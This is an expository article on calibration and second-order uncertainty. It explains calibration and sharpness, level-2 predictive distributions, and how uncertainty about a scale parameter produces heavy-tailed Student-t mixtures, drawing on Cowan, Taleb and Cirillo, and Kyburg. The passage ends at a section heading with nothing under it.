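# Uncertainty about a model's own calibration: distributions over scale and confidence

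## What does it mean for a model to be unsure of its own calibration?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 30 of them, its forecasts are calibrated on those days. Meteorologists developed much of the method for checking calibration, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks.

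A calibration check can show that a model's stated uncertainty is too small. An obvious repair is to widen it by some factor, but the data seldom determine that factor exactly. One response is to treat the factor as unknown, give it a probability distribution, and average over it. Such a model is "unsure of its own calibration" in the limited, technical sense that its output includes a distribution over how wide its uncertainty should be.

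People can also be unsure of their own calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but the doctor now has a reason to be less confident. Some philosophers suggest that she should treat herself as a measuring instrument and match her confidence to her expected reliability. This works only as well as she can estimate her reliability, and she may have little evidence for that estimate.

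### The vocabulary of forecasts

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes of one case. For tomorrow's rain, it might be 30% rain and 70% dry. For tomorrow's noon temperature, it might be a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 °C. The scale parameter, usually the standard deviation σ, sets how wide such a distribution is. If σ is 2 °C, the bell curve puts 80% of its probability between about 17.4 and 22.6 °C. The width can matter as much as the centre. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a predicted product lifetime of 1,000 hours give or take 1 with the same prediction give or take 500.

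Classifiers, which assign probabilities to labels, have a comparable setting called the temperature. The classifier divides its raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, and a larger temperature means less confidence.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, so if 80 of 100 noon temperatures fall inside their intervals, coverage is 80%. Overconfidence means intervals that are too narrow, or stated probabilities of being right that exceed the observed frequency, as when a classifier gives each of 100 labels a 90% chance of being correct and only 75 are. Wang (2023) reports in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. This is partly because further training pushes a network's probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after it has minimised its classification errors on the training data, and its accuracy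 on new cases doesn't justify the added confidence.

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. An interval of 20 ± 1 °C is sharper than one of 20 ± 5 °C, even if the temperature turns out to be 31 °C. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, while calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. We can therefore measure a forecast's sharpness as soon as it is made, but we need outcomes to assess its calibration.

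Two more terms classify uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data lets a model do better than 50% for heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge that more data could remove. For example, we can estimate a bent coin's chance of heads much more closely after three thousand tosses than after three. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact probabilities for a case would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes were still possible.

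The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coins suggest. According to *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025), an observer who knew a tossed coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon did something similar in the 1960s, when they built a device that improved on the standard odds at roulette (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). Researchers also use the two terms in different ways, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a two-way split cannot capture all the concepts they want it to cover. The split is still good enough to classify uncertainty about calibration. The width of a bell curve may describe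 pure chance, but doubt about whether that width is correct is epistemic, because observing more outcomes would reduce it.

### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, that case alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong, because events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. Höltgen therefore defines calibration for a set of predictions, whose sum should equal the number of events that occur. Calibrated predictions can then be used to tell how many events will occur, but not which ones. For example, about 60 events should occur for a hundred predictions of 0.6, and about 90 for a hundred predictions of 0.9.

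*On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the same point with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. The chance of winning is 75%. Over 100 deals, the player can expect to win between about 66% and 82% of the time, and over 1,000 deals, between 72% and 78%. On one deal, the success rate can only be 0 or 100%, so a margin of error around 75% has no useful meaning.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a forecaster can be calibrated and still be useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. The second forecaster is also calibrated, because it rains on half the days, so checking calibration alone cannot distinguish the two. The paper also cites a 1998 proof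 by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, without any expert knowledge of weather.

Like forecasts of yes-or-no events, interval forecasts can be equally well calibrated but differ in sharpness, meaning how narrow they are. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which a computer drew a number μ at random, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and states that curve. A "climatological" forecaster doesn't see μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Each forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes, but the climatological ones are 41% wider. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that calibration allows.

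The simulation also included a case from the meteorologist Hamill, in which a master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One student always sets the centre half a unit too high, another sets it half a unit too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast is wrong, but the pooled record can look well calibrated because errors in opposite directions cancel. A short calculation shows that the 80% intervals of the two biased students contain the outcome about 75% of the time and those of the third student about 90%, which averages to almost exactly 80%.

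Testing calibration on smaller sets of cases can reveal errors that the full set hides. *On Individual Risk* gives the example of a climate where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, but fails when an examiner checks only the odd days, because it rained on every one of them. Calling a model "calibrated" is therefore incomplete without naming the cases, since a model may be calibrated over a whole year but overconfident every winter.

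### Eighty per cent stated, sixty observed

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 intervals, each at 80% confidence, and 60 of them contain the outcome. If the intervals really had 80% coverage and the hits were independent, the number of hits would average 80 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Sixty is five standard deviations below that average, too far to plausibly be bad luck, so the forecaster is overconfident.

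It is harder to say how overconfident the model is. The best estimate of its real coverage is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A conventional 95% range therefore runs from about 50% to 70%.

The same doubt can be expressed as doubt about the scale parameter. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and the centres are right, only the width can be wrong. An 80% interval extends 1.28 stated standard deviations either side of the centre. If it actually covers 60% of outcomes, it extends only 0.84 true standard deviations, so the true σ is about 1.52 times the stated σ. The factor would be 1.37 if actual coverage were 65%, and 1.70 if it were 55%.

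Multiplying every σ by 1.52 corrects the overconfidence as well as one number can, but it ignores the range from 1.37 to 1.70, which itself covers only one standard error each way. A user can instead represent the uncertainty about the multiplier with a meta-distribution, which is a probability distribution over a scale or confidence parameter, or over a probability. Averaging normal distributions of different widths according to that meta-distribution gives a scale mixture, a predictive distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

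All of this assumes the 100 cases are independent. If they were 100 temperature forecasts from a single heatwave, one misjudgement about the heatwave could account for most of the misses, and the real uncertainty about coverage would be well above 5 points.

### Why the record may not settle the matter

The doubt that comes from a small calibration set is the easiest to quantify. The calibration set consists of cases, separate from the training data, that the modeller uses to measure errors and set the width of the intervals. Conformal prediction, a standard method, chooses the width so that the intervals reach a target coverage on average over all the calibration sets the modeller might have drawn. Any particular set leaves the intervals somewhat too wide or too narrow. For a 90% target, the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation in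 actual coverage of about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and a little under 1 point with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 cases as enough for most purposes.

A dataset of a thousand cases may still include very few of the cases that matter. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give the example of an aircraft designer who wants to know the error of a stress prediction for each region of the airframe, but whose costly data include few cases from some regions.

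The standard error formula does not capture the added uncertainty when a model is used in a new domain, because it assumes that every case, past and future, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on its own patients, and a second hospital then adopts it for a different population. Testing ten thousand more patients at the first hospital would shrink the standard error almost to nothing, but it would still be unclear how the model performs at the second.

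The world can also change while the domain stays the same. If it rained on only 40% of the days to which a forecaster gave 70%, the natural correction is to read each "70%" as "40%". Foster and Hart observe that this correction depends on when one calculates it. The frequency of rain on such days may drift, so a correction calculated from the last decade can be wrong for the next.

A modeller building a meta-distribution needs different kinds of evidence for these doubts. The modeller can estimate the uncertainty due to a small sample from the count of past hits and misses. Estimating the uncertainty due to a new domain or a changed world requires something else, such as a record of how models performed after similar changes, or judgement. A meta-distribution that reflects only sampling error will be too narrow wherever the other two doubts apply.

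### Three levels of output

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sorts a model's possible outputs into three kinds, numbered 0 to 2. The paper deals with classification, but the scheme also applies to quantities such as temperature.

| Level | Output | Rain tomorrow | Noon temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a point | "rain" | 20 °C |
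| 1 | a distribution | 70% rain, 30% dry | bell curve centred on 20 °C, σ = 2 °C |
| 2 | a distribution over distributions | chance of rain probably between 55% and 85%, with a mean of 70% | bell curve centred on 20 °C, σ probably between 1.5 and 3 °C |

An observer can compare a level 0 output with what happened. Checking a level 1 output takes many cases, but the output can be compared with the real chance of each outcome, which shows up as a frequency. Bengs and colleagues argue that there is nothing comparable for level 2. Each case has one true probability, and the spread of a level 2 distribution describes the learner's state of knowledge, which the data don't contain.

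Jessica Hullman concedes in her blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* that level 2 doesn't help a person who acts on the prediction alone, because that person can do no better than to treat calibrated probabilities as the true ones. She sees the value of level 2 in communicating what one believes and in finding the fault when a model goes wrong.

People who build such models often hope that level 2 will correct overconfidence. For the forecaster with 60 hits out of 100, level 2 would give weight to values of σ 1.5 times the stated one or larger, and the averaged distribution would widen accordingly. The builders also hope that the spread of level 2 will show where the model has little information. According to *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026), a user can read this spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty if level 2 is itself calibrated.

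An opposing concern is that level 2 only makes overconfidence harder to see, since a meta-distribution can be too narrow just as a σ can be too small. Bengs and colleagues show that this happens with one common way of training level 2 models, which penalises the model for the average error of all the distributions to which it gives weight. With the usual penalties, spreading the weight can only raise that average, so training favours a model that puts all its weight on one distribution. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, the model assigns all its weight to a 0.6 chance of heads and so expresses no doubt about that figure, just as it would after 600 heads in 1,000.

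*Can we trust our models?* (2026) warns that a level 2 model can be calibrated on average even though predictions with the same mean but different spreads are each miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 200 events a mean probability of 70%, with a narrow spread for 100 of them and a wide spread for the other 100. If 60 events in the narrow group and 80 in the wide group occur, the total is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model is therefore calibrated on average, but it is overconfident in the narrow group, where its stated uncertainty is lowest.

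## Why does uncertainty about the spread make the tails heavier?

A scale mixture averages bell curves of different widths, and we can write that average as an integral. Let μ be the known centre, φ(x; μ, σ) the normal density of an outcome x for a given σ, and f(σ) the meta-distribution. Then:

g(x) = ∫₀^∞ φ(x; μ, σ) f(σ) dσ

Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, start from this integral. Simulating it means drawing a σ from f, then drawing one outcome from the bell curve with that σ. After many repetitions, the outcomes follow g. The mixture is still symmetric around μ, but it has a different shape from a bell curve.

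### Averaging two bell curves

The simplest meta-distribution has only two values. Suppose the centre is 0 and σ is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If σ is 0.5, an error beyond ±3 is more than six standard deviations out, which almost never happens. If σ is 1.5, it is more than two standard deviations out, which happens 4.55% of the time. The average probability is 2.3%, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution with σ = 1.

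The average σ is 1 in both cases, but the mixture has a larger variance because its average σ² is 1.25. The larger variance explains only part of the increase in errors beyond ±3. A normal distribution with variance 1.25 produces such errors 0.73% of the time, about a third as often as the mixture.

| Size of error | Normal, σ = 1 | Normal, variance 1.25 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| beyond ±1 | 31.7% | 37.1% | 27.5% |
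| beyond ±3 | 0.27% | 0.73% | 2.3% |
| beyond ±6 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 32,000 |

The mixture has fewer errors beyond ±1 than either normal distribution and far more beyond ±6. Uncertainty about σ moves probability from the middle distances to both the centre and the tails.

The tails get heavier because raising σ increases the chance of a distant outcome by more than lowering σ by the same amount reduces it. Taleb (2011), in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, gives the example of an outcome above 6. With σ = 1.5, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Lowering σ to 1.2 can reduce the chance by at most that amount, but raising it to 1.8 increases the chance to about 43 in 100,000. If σ is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average chance is nearly seven times the chance at 1.5.

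A small doubt about σ raises the probability that an error will exceed any distance greater than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations, and lowers it for any smaller distance. Differentiating the tail probability twice with respect to σ gives this threshold.

The mixture can describe two different situations. If σ varies from case to case, as when an instrument is steadier on some days than on others, then in the long run about 2.3% of errors will fall beyond ±3. If σ is fixed but unknown, the long-run share will not be 2.3%. Among 1,000 errors, about 45 will fall beyond ±3 if σ is 1.5, and almost certainly none will if σ is 0.5. The mixture still gives the right odds for the next error, given what the forecaster knows, but a forecast for all 1,000 errors together must account for their shared σ.

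### Kurtosis

Kurtosis is a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Raising deviations to the fourth power gives great weight to the largest ones. Every normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its width.

The kurtosis of a scale mixture follows in a few lines. For a given σ, the average squared deviation is σ² and the average fourth power is 3σ⁴. Averaging over the meta-distribution, which we write as E[·], gives a variance of E[σ²] and a fourth moment of 3E[σ⁴]. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so E[σ⁴] = E[σ²]² + Var(σ²). Therefore:

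kurtosis = 3E[σ⁴] / E[σ²]² = 3(1 + Var(σ²) / E[σ²]²)

Var(σ²) is zero if σ is known and positive otherwise, so any uncertainty about σ raises the kurtosis above 3. In the two-value example, σ² is 0.25 or 2.25, with a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 1, so the kurtosis is 3(1 + 1/1.25²) = 4.92.

This result assumes that the centre is known. Taleb points out that uncertainty about both the centre and the spread can lower the kurtosis, because it can produce a distribution with two humps. If σ is 1 and the centre is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the kurtosis is 2.5.

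### From a gamma distribution to Student's t

A continuous meta-distribution usually leaves an integral with no simple solution. The best-known exception puts a gamma distribution on the precision, which is 1/σ². A gamma distribution covers the positive numbers and has a shape parameter and a scale parameter. In *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, Hanson (2007) gives a short derivation that he credits to Dose and von der Linden.

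Let σ₀ be the stated standard deviation, and write the true one as σ = σ₀/√ω. If ω is 1, the stated value is right, and if ω is 0.25, the true σ is twice the stated one. Give ω a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/a, so that a large a means confidence in σ₀:

p(ω) ∝ ω^(a−1) e^(−aω)

Let z = (x − μ)/σ₀ be the error measured in stated standard deviations. For a given ω, the normal density of z is proportional to √ω e^(−ωz²/2). Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over ω gives:

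g(z) ∝ ∫₀^∞ ω^(a−1/2) e^(−ω(a + z²/2)) dω ∝ (a + z²/2)^(−(a+1/2))

The last step substitutes u = ω(a + z²/2), which takes the bracket outside the integral and leaves only a constant behind. With ν = 2a, the result is:

g(z) ∝ (1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

This is the Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, its density falls as a power law, |z|^−(ν+1). With ν = 3, doubling an already large distance divides the density by about 16. For a normal distribution, going from 3 to 6 standard deviations divides the density by about 730,000, and going from 6 to 12 divides it by far more.

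BUQEYE's *Student t distribution as a mixture of Gaussians*, a tutorial for physicists, demonstrates the result by simulation. The program draws 6,000 precisions from a gamma distribution, then draws one outcome from the bell curve with each precision. A histogram of the outcomes follows the Student-t curve with two degrees of freedom.

A Student-t distribution has infinite kurtosis at four degrees of freedom or fewer, infinite variance at two or fewer, and no mean at one. The multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore a more useful summary than the variance when there are few degrees of freedom.

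Averaging over an uncertain parameter can give other distributions heavy tails. Taleb and Cirillo note that averaging an exponential distribution over a gamma-distributed rate gives a Pareto-type distribution, which also has a power-law tail.

### The error on the error

Using the Student-t distribution requires deciding how uncertain σ is. In *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, Cowan (2018) expresses this uncertainty as a single number r, the "error on the error". Physicists often state a systematic error to allow for problems such as an imperfect calibration or an approximate theory, and they may know its size only roughly.

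Let v be the estimated variance. Cowan defines r as half the relative uncertainty in v:

r = ½ × (standard deviation of v) / (mean of v)

The factor of one half is there because squaring doubles a small relative error. This makes r approximately the relative uncertainty of the stated standard deviation, so r = 0.2 means the stated value is uncertain by about 20%. The approximation is good even for large r, and at r = 1 the exact relative uncertainty is 1.09.

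Cowan then assumes that v follows a gamma distribution whose mean is the true variance. The error divided by √v has a Student-t distribution with this many degrees of freedom:

ν = 1/(2r²)

| r | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval, in stated standard deviations | Chance of an error beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite (normal) | ±1.96 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 50 | ±2.01 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | ±2.17 | 1.1% |
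| 0.5 | 2 | ±4.30 | 9.5% |
| 0.71 | 1 | ±12.7 | 20% |

An r of 0.2 widens the 95% interval by only 11%, but it quadruples the probability of an error beyond ±3. Someone who looks only at 95% intervals could easily conclude that 20% uncertainty about σ doesn't matter.

Each value of r also corresponds to a number of repeated measurements. A variance estimated from n normally distributed measurements has r = 1/√(2(n−1)), so it takes 51 measurements to reach r = 0.1. With two measurements, r is 0.71. A physicist who has analysed the data in two ways and can judge the error only from the difference between the answers is in the same position. Cowan writes that systematic errors are commonly uncertain by several tens of percent. For errors that come from theoretical approximations, he thinks a different but still reasonable method could change the value by 50% or even a factor of two.

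Uncertainty about σ also changes how measurements combine. Cowan averages five measurements of one quantity, all close to 10, each with a statistical error of 1 and a systematic error of 1. He then changes one to 20. If the systematic errors are almost exactly known (r = 0.01), the average rises from 10 to 12, and the half-width of its 68% interval stays at 0.63. With r = 0.2, the average rises only to 10.75, and the half-width grows from 0.65 to 0.78.

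Making every systematic error 20% larger doesn't have this effect. The half-width becomes 0.70 with or without the outlier, and the outlier still moves the average to 12. The Student-t model gives less weight to a measurement that disagrees with the others, because the disagreement is evidence that its σ was too small. For the same reason, if two measurements agree better than their stated errors predict, Cowan's interval for their average can shrink slightly.

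This protection reduces accuracy only slightly if the errors are normal. Hanson simulated 10,000 data sets of 20 values each and analysed them with both a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The normal analysis was only about 4% more accurate on normally distributed data, and it was much less accurate on data with many outliers.

### Two readings of the gamma distribution

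Hanson's derivation and Cowan's model lead to the same distribution, but their gamma distributions describe different things. In Cowan's model the true variance is fixed, and the gamma distribution describes how the estimate v would vary if physicists repeated the experiment. In Hanson's Bayesian derivation the stated σ₀ is fixed, and the gamma distribution describes someone's belief about the true precision.

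*Implementing Errors on Errors* (Mishima and Oda, 2025) compares Cowan's model with a Bayesian one that the physicist Giulio D'Agostini proposed in 1999. Both models give a gamma distribution to the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance, but Cowan treats the estimated variance as random, while D'Agostini treats the true variance as random. The two models match exactly when the gamma distribution's shape parameter k and rate parameter λ both equal 1/(4r²). Both then give a Student-t distribution with 2k, or 1/(2r²), degrees of freedom.

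D'Agostini recommended slightly different values, k ≈ 1.29 and λ ≈ 0.589, which give about 2.6 degrees of freedom. He chose them so that the true σ would equal the stated one on average, with an uncertainty as large as the value itself. Mishima and Oda prefer k = λ = 1, which corresponds to r = 0.5 and two degrees of freedom. Under their choice, the ratio of stated to true variance averages 1, but the true σ averages 1.77 times the stated one. Whether the stated error is right on average therefore depends on whether one averages σ or the precision.

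The two approaches, which Mishima and Oda call structurally equivalent, have equivalent formulas but different guarantees. For a single measurement, Cowan's exact interval contains the true value at the stated rate whatever the true σ is, as long as the estimates scatter as he assumes. The Bayesian interval reaches the stated rate on average over the meta-distribution of σ, and it may fall short if σ is larger than expected.

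A Bayesian can derive the matching gamma distribution from Cowan's assumption by using a uniform prior on log σ. Someone who already knows something about σ would use a different prior and get different degrees of freedom. In practice, both approaches often take r from expert judgement, and their guarantees are then no better than that judgement.

### Four past errors

The second layer works best where the data determine the meta-distribution. Suppose an instrument is known to have no bias, so its errors are centred on zero, and the user has recorded four independent, normally distributed errors. The average of their squares, s², estimates the variance with four degrees of freedom. The user wants an interval that will contain the next error 95% of the time.

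If the user treats s as the true σ, the 95% interval is ±1.96s. It contains the next error only about 88% of the time, so it misses more than twice as often as intended. This happens even though s² is right on average, because samples that make s too small add more misses than samples that make s too large remove.

The next error divided by s has a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the error is therefore ±2.78s, which covers exactly 95% of new errors. The second layer corrects the overconfidence by making the intervals 42% wider.

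A single correction factor fixes coverage at only one level. If we keep the normal distribution and multiply s by 1.42, the 95% intervals contain 95% of errors, but the 50% intervals contain 61% and the 99% intervals contain only 97.8%. The Student-t intervals have the right coverage at every level because the distribution has the right shape as well as the right width.

As with conformal prediction, this 95% is an average over the records the user might have had. If s is half the true σ, the interval ±2.78s covers only 83% of new errors. A longer record helps, and with 40 past errors the multiplier falls to 2.02.

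In this example, r and the gamma distribution follow from how estimated variances scatter when errors are normal, independent and equally wide, so the modeller doesn't have to choose them. Taleb contrasts this with forecasting, where the uncertainty concerns future values of σ and there may be no growing sample to shrink the tails. When the modeller does have to choose the meta-distribution, its shape becomes important.

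### The tail depends on the meta-distribution

An outcome far from the centre can be either an extremely rare draw from a bell curve of ordinary width or a fairly common draw from an unusually wide one. The further out the outcome is, the more likely the second explanation is. The far tail of a mixture therefore depends on how much probability the meta-distribution gives to very large values of σ.

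Touchette and Beck, in *Asymptotics of superstatistics*, analyse this in physical systems such as turbulent flows, where a quantity like temperature varies from place to place. They find that the precision contributing most to the mixture falls towards zero as the energy increases. If the meta-distribution of the precision follows a power law near zero, the tail of the mixture is also a power law, whatever the meta-distribution's shape elsewhere.

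Four meta-distributions illustrate the range:

- **Bounded σ.** If σ cannot exceed some maximum, the tail eventually falls as fast as that of the widest bell curve allowed. The two-value mixture has heavy tails compared with a normal distribution of equal variance, but it still decays in the normal way.
- **Exponential variance.** If σ² follows an exponential distribution, the mixture is a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by the same factor for every extra unit of distance. Beck, in *Stretched exponentials from superstatistics*, covers this case as part of a larger family.
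- **Lognormal σ.** If the logarithm of σ follows a bell curve, the tail is heavier than the Laplace tail but lighter than any power law.
- **Inverse-gamma variance.** This is the gamma distribution on the precision again, and it gives the power-law tail of the Student-t distribution.

These differences can be invisible in ordinary data. The table below compares four mixtures, one of each kind, all with a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 6.

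| Meta-distribution | Beyond ±3 | Beyond ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 0.5 (80% chance) or 3 (20% chance) | 1.7% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| exponential σ² (Laplace) | 1.4% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| lognormal σ | 1.3% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| inverse-gamma σ² (Student-t with ν = 6, rescaled) | 1.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| none (normal) | 0.27% | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

We would expect each of the four mixtures to put between 10 and 17 of 1,000 outcomes beyond ±3. Chance alone can shift such a count by three or four, so 1,000 outcomes would barely separate the mixtures, but they would rule out the normal distribution, which should put about three beyond ±3. At ±10, the heaviest tail has more than 10,000 times the probability of the lightest. The order is also reversed, since the bounded mixture has the most outcomes beyond ±3 and the fewest beyond ±10.

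The choice of distribution for the precision matters when planning for the worst case in a long record. *Extreme Value Laws for Superstatistics* (Rabassa and Beck, 2014) studies the largest of many outcomes, such as storm surges that overtop flood defences. If the precision has a gamma distribution, the largest outcome follows a Fréchet distribution, which also has a power-law tail. If the precision has a lognormal or inverse-gamma distribution, the largest outcome follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is much lighter.

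Averaging over σ is therefore a good reason to expect tails heavier than normal, but on its own it doesn't determine how heavy they are far from the centre. Cowan says he uses the gamma distribution because it is flexible and reasonable and makes the mathematics simple. Those are good reasons to use it for a 95% interval, but weak evidence about events ten standard deviations out, where the probability depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of an enormous σ. Checking whether real tails match the model's requires a record of actual errors.

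### Errors on errors on errors

If σ is uncertain, the estimate of its uncertainty is uncertain too. Taleb and Cirillo apply this argument to any number of layers. In the first layer, a proportional error of ε₁ gives two equally likely values, σ(1 + ε₁) and σ(1 − ε₁). The second layer multiplies each of these by (1 + ε₂) or (1 − ε₂), and so on. After n layers there are 2ⁿ equally likely combinations, and the predictive distribution is the average of their bell curves.

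Suppose first that the error rate is the same number ε in every layer. Then:

variance = σ²(1 + ε²)ⁿ

kurtosis = 3 × [(1 + 6ε² + ε⁴) / (1 + ε²)²]ⁿ

One layer with ε = 0.5 is the two-value mixture from earlier, which has a kurtosis of 4.92. Each further layer multiplies both the variance and the kurtosis by a factor greater than 1, so both grow without limit. The next table shows how many times more likely an outcome above 3, 5 or 10 original standard deviations becomes after 25 layers.

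| Error rate per layer | Above 3σ | Above 5σ | Above 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 1.09 times | 1.94 times | 3,347 times |
| ε = 0.1 | 8.64 times | 5,321 times | 3.62 × 10¹⁸ times |

The 2019 paper gives 3.62 × 10¹⁸ for an error rate of 0.01, but this appears to be a labelling mistake. Direct calculation gives that figure for ε = 0.1, and Taleb's 2011 version of the same table has the labels in the right order. The figure is so large mainly because the chance of an outcome above 10σ is only about 8 in 10²⁴ under a normal distribution. With ε = 0.1, it rises to about 3 in 100,000.

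Taleb and Cirillo conclude that even an error rate of 0.00001% makes the variance infinite if the layers go on forever. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) presents this result as the opposite of the central limit theorem, because the layers lead away from a normal distribution instead of toward one.

The conclusion is correct as a limit, but approaching it takes a very large number of layers. The variance doubles after about 70 layers with ε = 0.1, about 6,900 with ε = 0.01, and about 70 trillion with ε = 0.00001%.

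As more layers are added, the typical σ shrinks because each pair of factors (1 + ε) and (1 − ε) multiplies to slightly less than 1, while the average of σ² grows. After 1,000 layers with ε = 0.1, the median σ is less than 0.7% of the original, but a few very large values raise the variance to about 21,000 times its original value. This would be a poor description of anyone's doubts about a forecast. For any finite number of layers, σ also has a maximum, so the tail looks like a power law over a wide range but eventually falls off like that of a normal distribution.

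If the error rates shrink from layer to layer, the tails can be clearly heavier than normal without growing explosively. Taleb and Cirillo give an example with a first error rate of 0.2, where each later rate is 90% of the one before. Even with infinitely many layers, the variance rises only to 1.23σ². The fourth moment reaches 9.88σ⁴, compared with 3σ⁴ for the original normal distribution, which makes the kurtosis about 6.5. No combination of errors can make σ more than about 6.7 times its original value.

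Taleb and Cirillo's result therefore depends on how quickly doubts about σ shrink from one level to the next. If they stay equally large at every level, the variance grows without limit, and if they shrink quickly enough, the effect is moderate. Taleb argued in 2011 that forecasts belong in the first group and conventional sampling problems in the second. The mathematics doesn't establish that division, and it is hard to see what data could reveal the error rate at the tenth level. Taleb and Cirillo accept that a modeller may stop after a few levels if the stopping point is declared as a subjective choice. Whether such a regress is a good reason for doubt at all is a philosophical question.

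However many layers there are, they combine into one distribution over σ, so the result is still a single scale mixture. Taleb and Cirillo use this fact to look for a simpler formula. When many small, independent errors multiply the precision, its logarithm is a sum of many small terms, so the precision is approximately lognormal. The resulting integral has no closed-form solution, so they replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same relative spread, which gives a Student-t distribution.

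They describe this replacement as cautious because they expect the lognormal distribution's heavier right-hand tail to produce even more extreme outcomes, but the replacement overstates the far tail that the layers produce. The right-hand tail of the precision represents very narrow bell curves. Extreme outcomes come from precisions near zero, where the gamma distribution has far more probability than the lognormal. Touchette and Beck's analysis and the comparison at ±10 both put the Student-t tail above the lognormal one.

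## Is a distribution over a probability more than another probability?

Since the layers of doubt about σ combine into one predictive distribution, a sceptic might ask why a forecaster shouldn't write that distribution down directly. Philosophers and AI researchers debated this in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for yes-or-no events, where the sceptic's case is strongest.

### The collapse argument

The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1987 workshop paper that went online much later, argued that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually. His argument has three premises:

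1. Anyone who doubts a probability must have alternatives in mind. The person gives each alternative a weight, according to how likely it is to be the right one, and these weights form a meta-distribution.
2. The person's own probability for an event must equal the weighted average of the alternatives. Otherwise a cunning opponent could exploit the difference by betting against them.
3. A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Calculating this under each alternative and then averaging gives the same answer as calculating it once with the average probability.

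The distribution over the probability affects the choice only through its mean. Suppose two people both give rain a 70% chance. One is sure of the figure, while the other thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 70 cents to each.

The variance is also the same for both people. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second person can divide this into 0.17 from chance and 0.04 from doubt about the probability.

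Kyburg also considered the objection that the two layers are different kinds of thing. A die's loading is a physical fact, while the weights on the possible loadings are someone's beliefs. He asked whether combining them amounts to "mixing oil and water and calling it mayonnaise". He answered that a person betting on the tenth roll needs a degree of belief about that roll, and the loading matters only as a guide to it. If a die has a 90% chance of being fair and a 10% chance of always landing on two, the probability of a two is 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 = 25%, so an even-money bet on a two is a bad one.

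For a continuous outcome such as temperature, averaging also changes the shape of the distribution. Someone who states a Student-t distribution without mentioning σ makes the same forecast for the next outcome as someone who derives it from a gamma distribution on the precision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) made the general point with lotteries in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, also from 1987. If a distribution is drawn at random and an outcome is then drawn from it, no bet on a single outcome can distinguish this from a one-stage lottery with the averaged probabilities.

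### The regress objection

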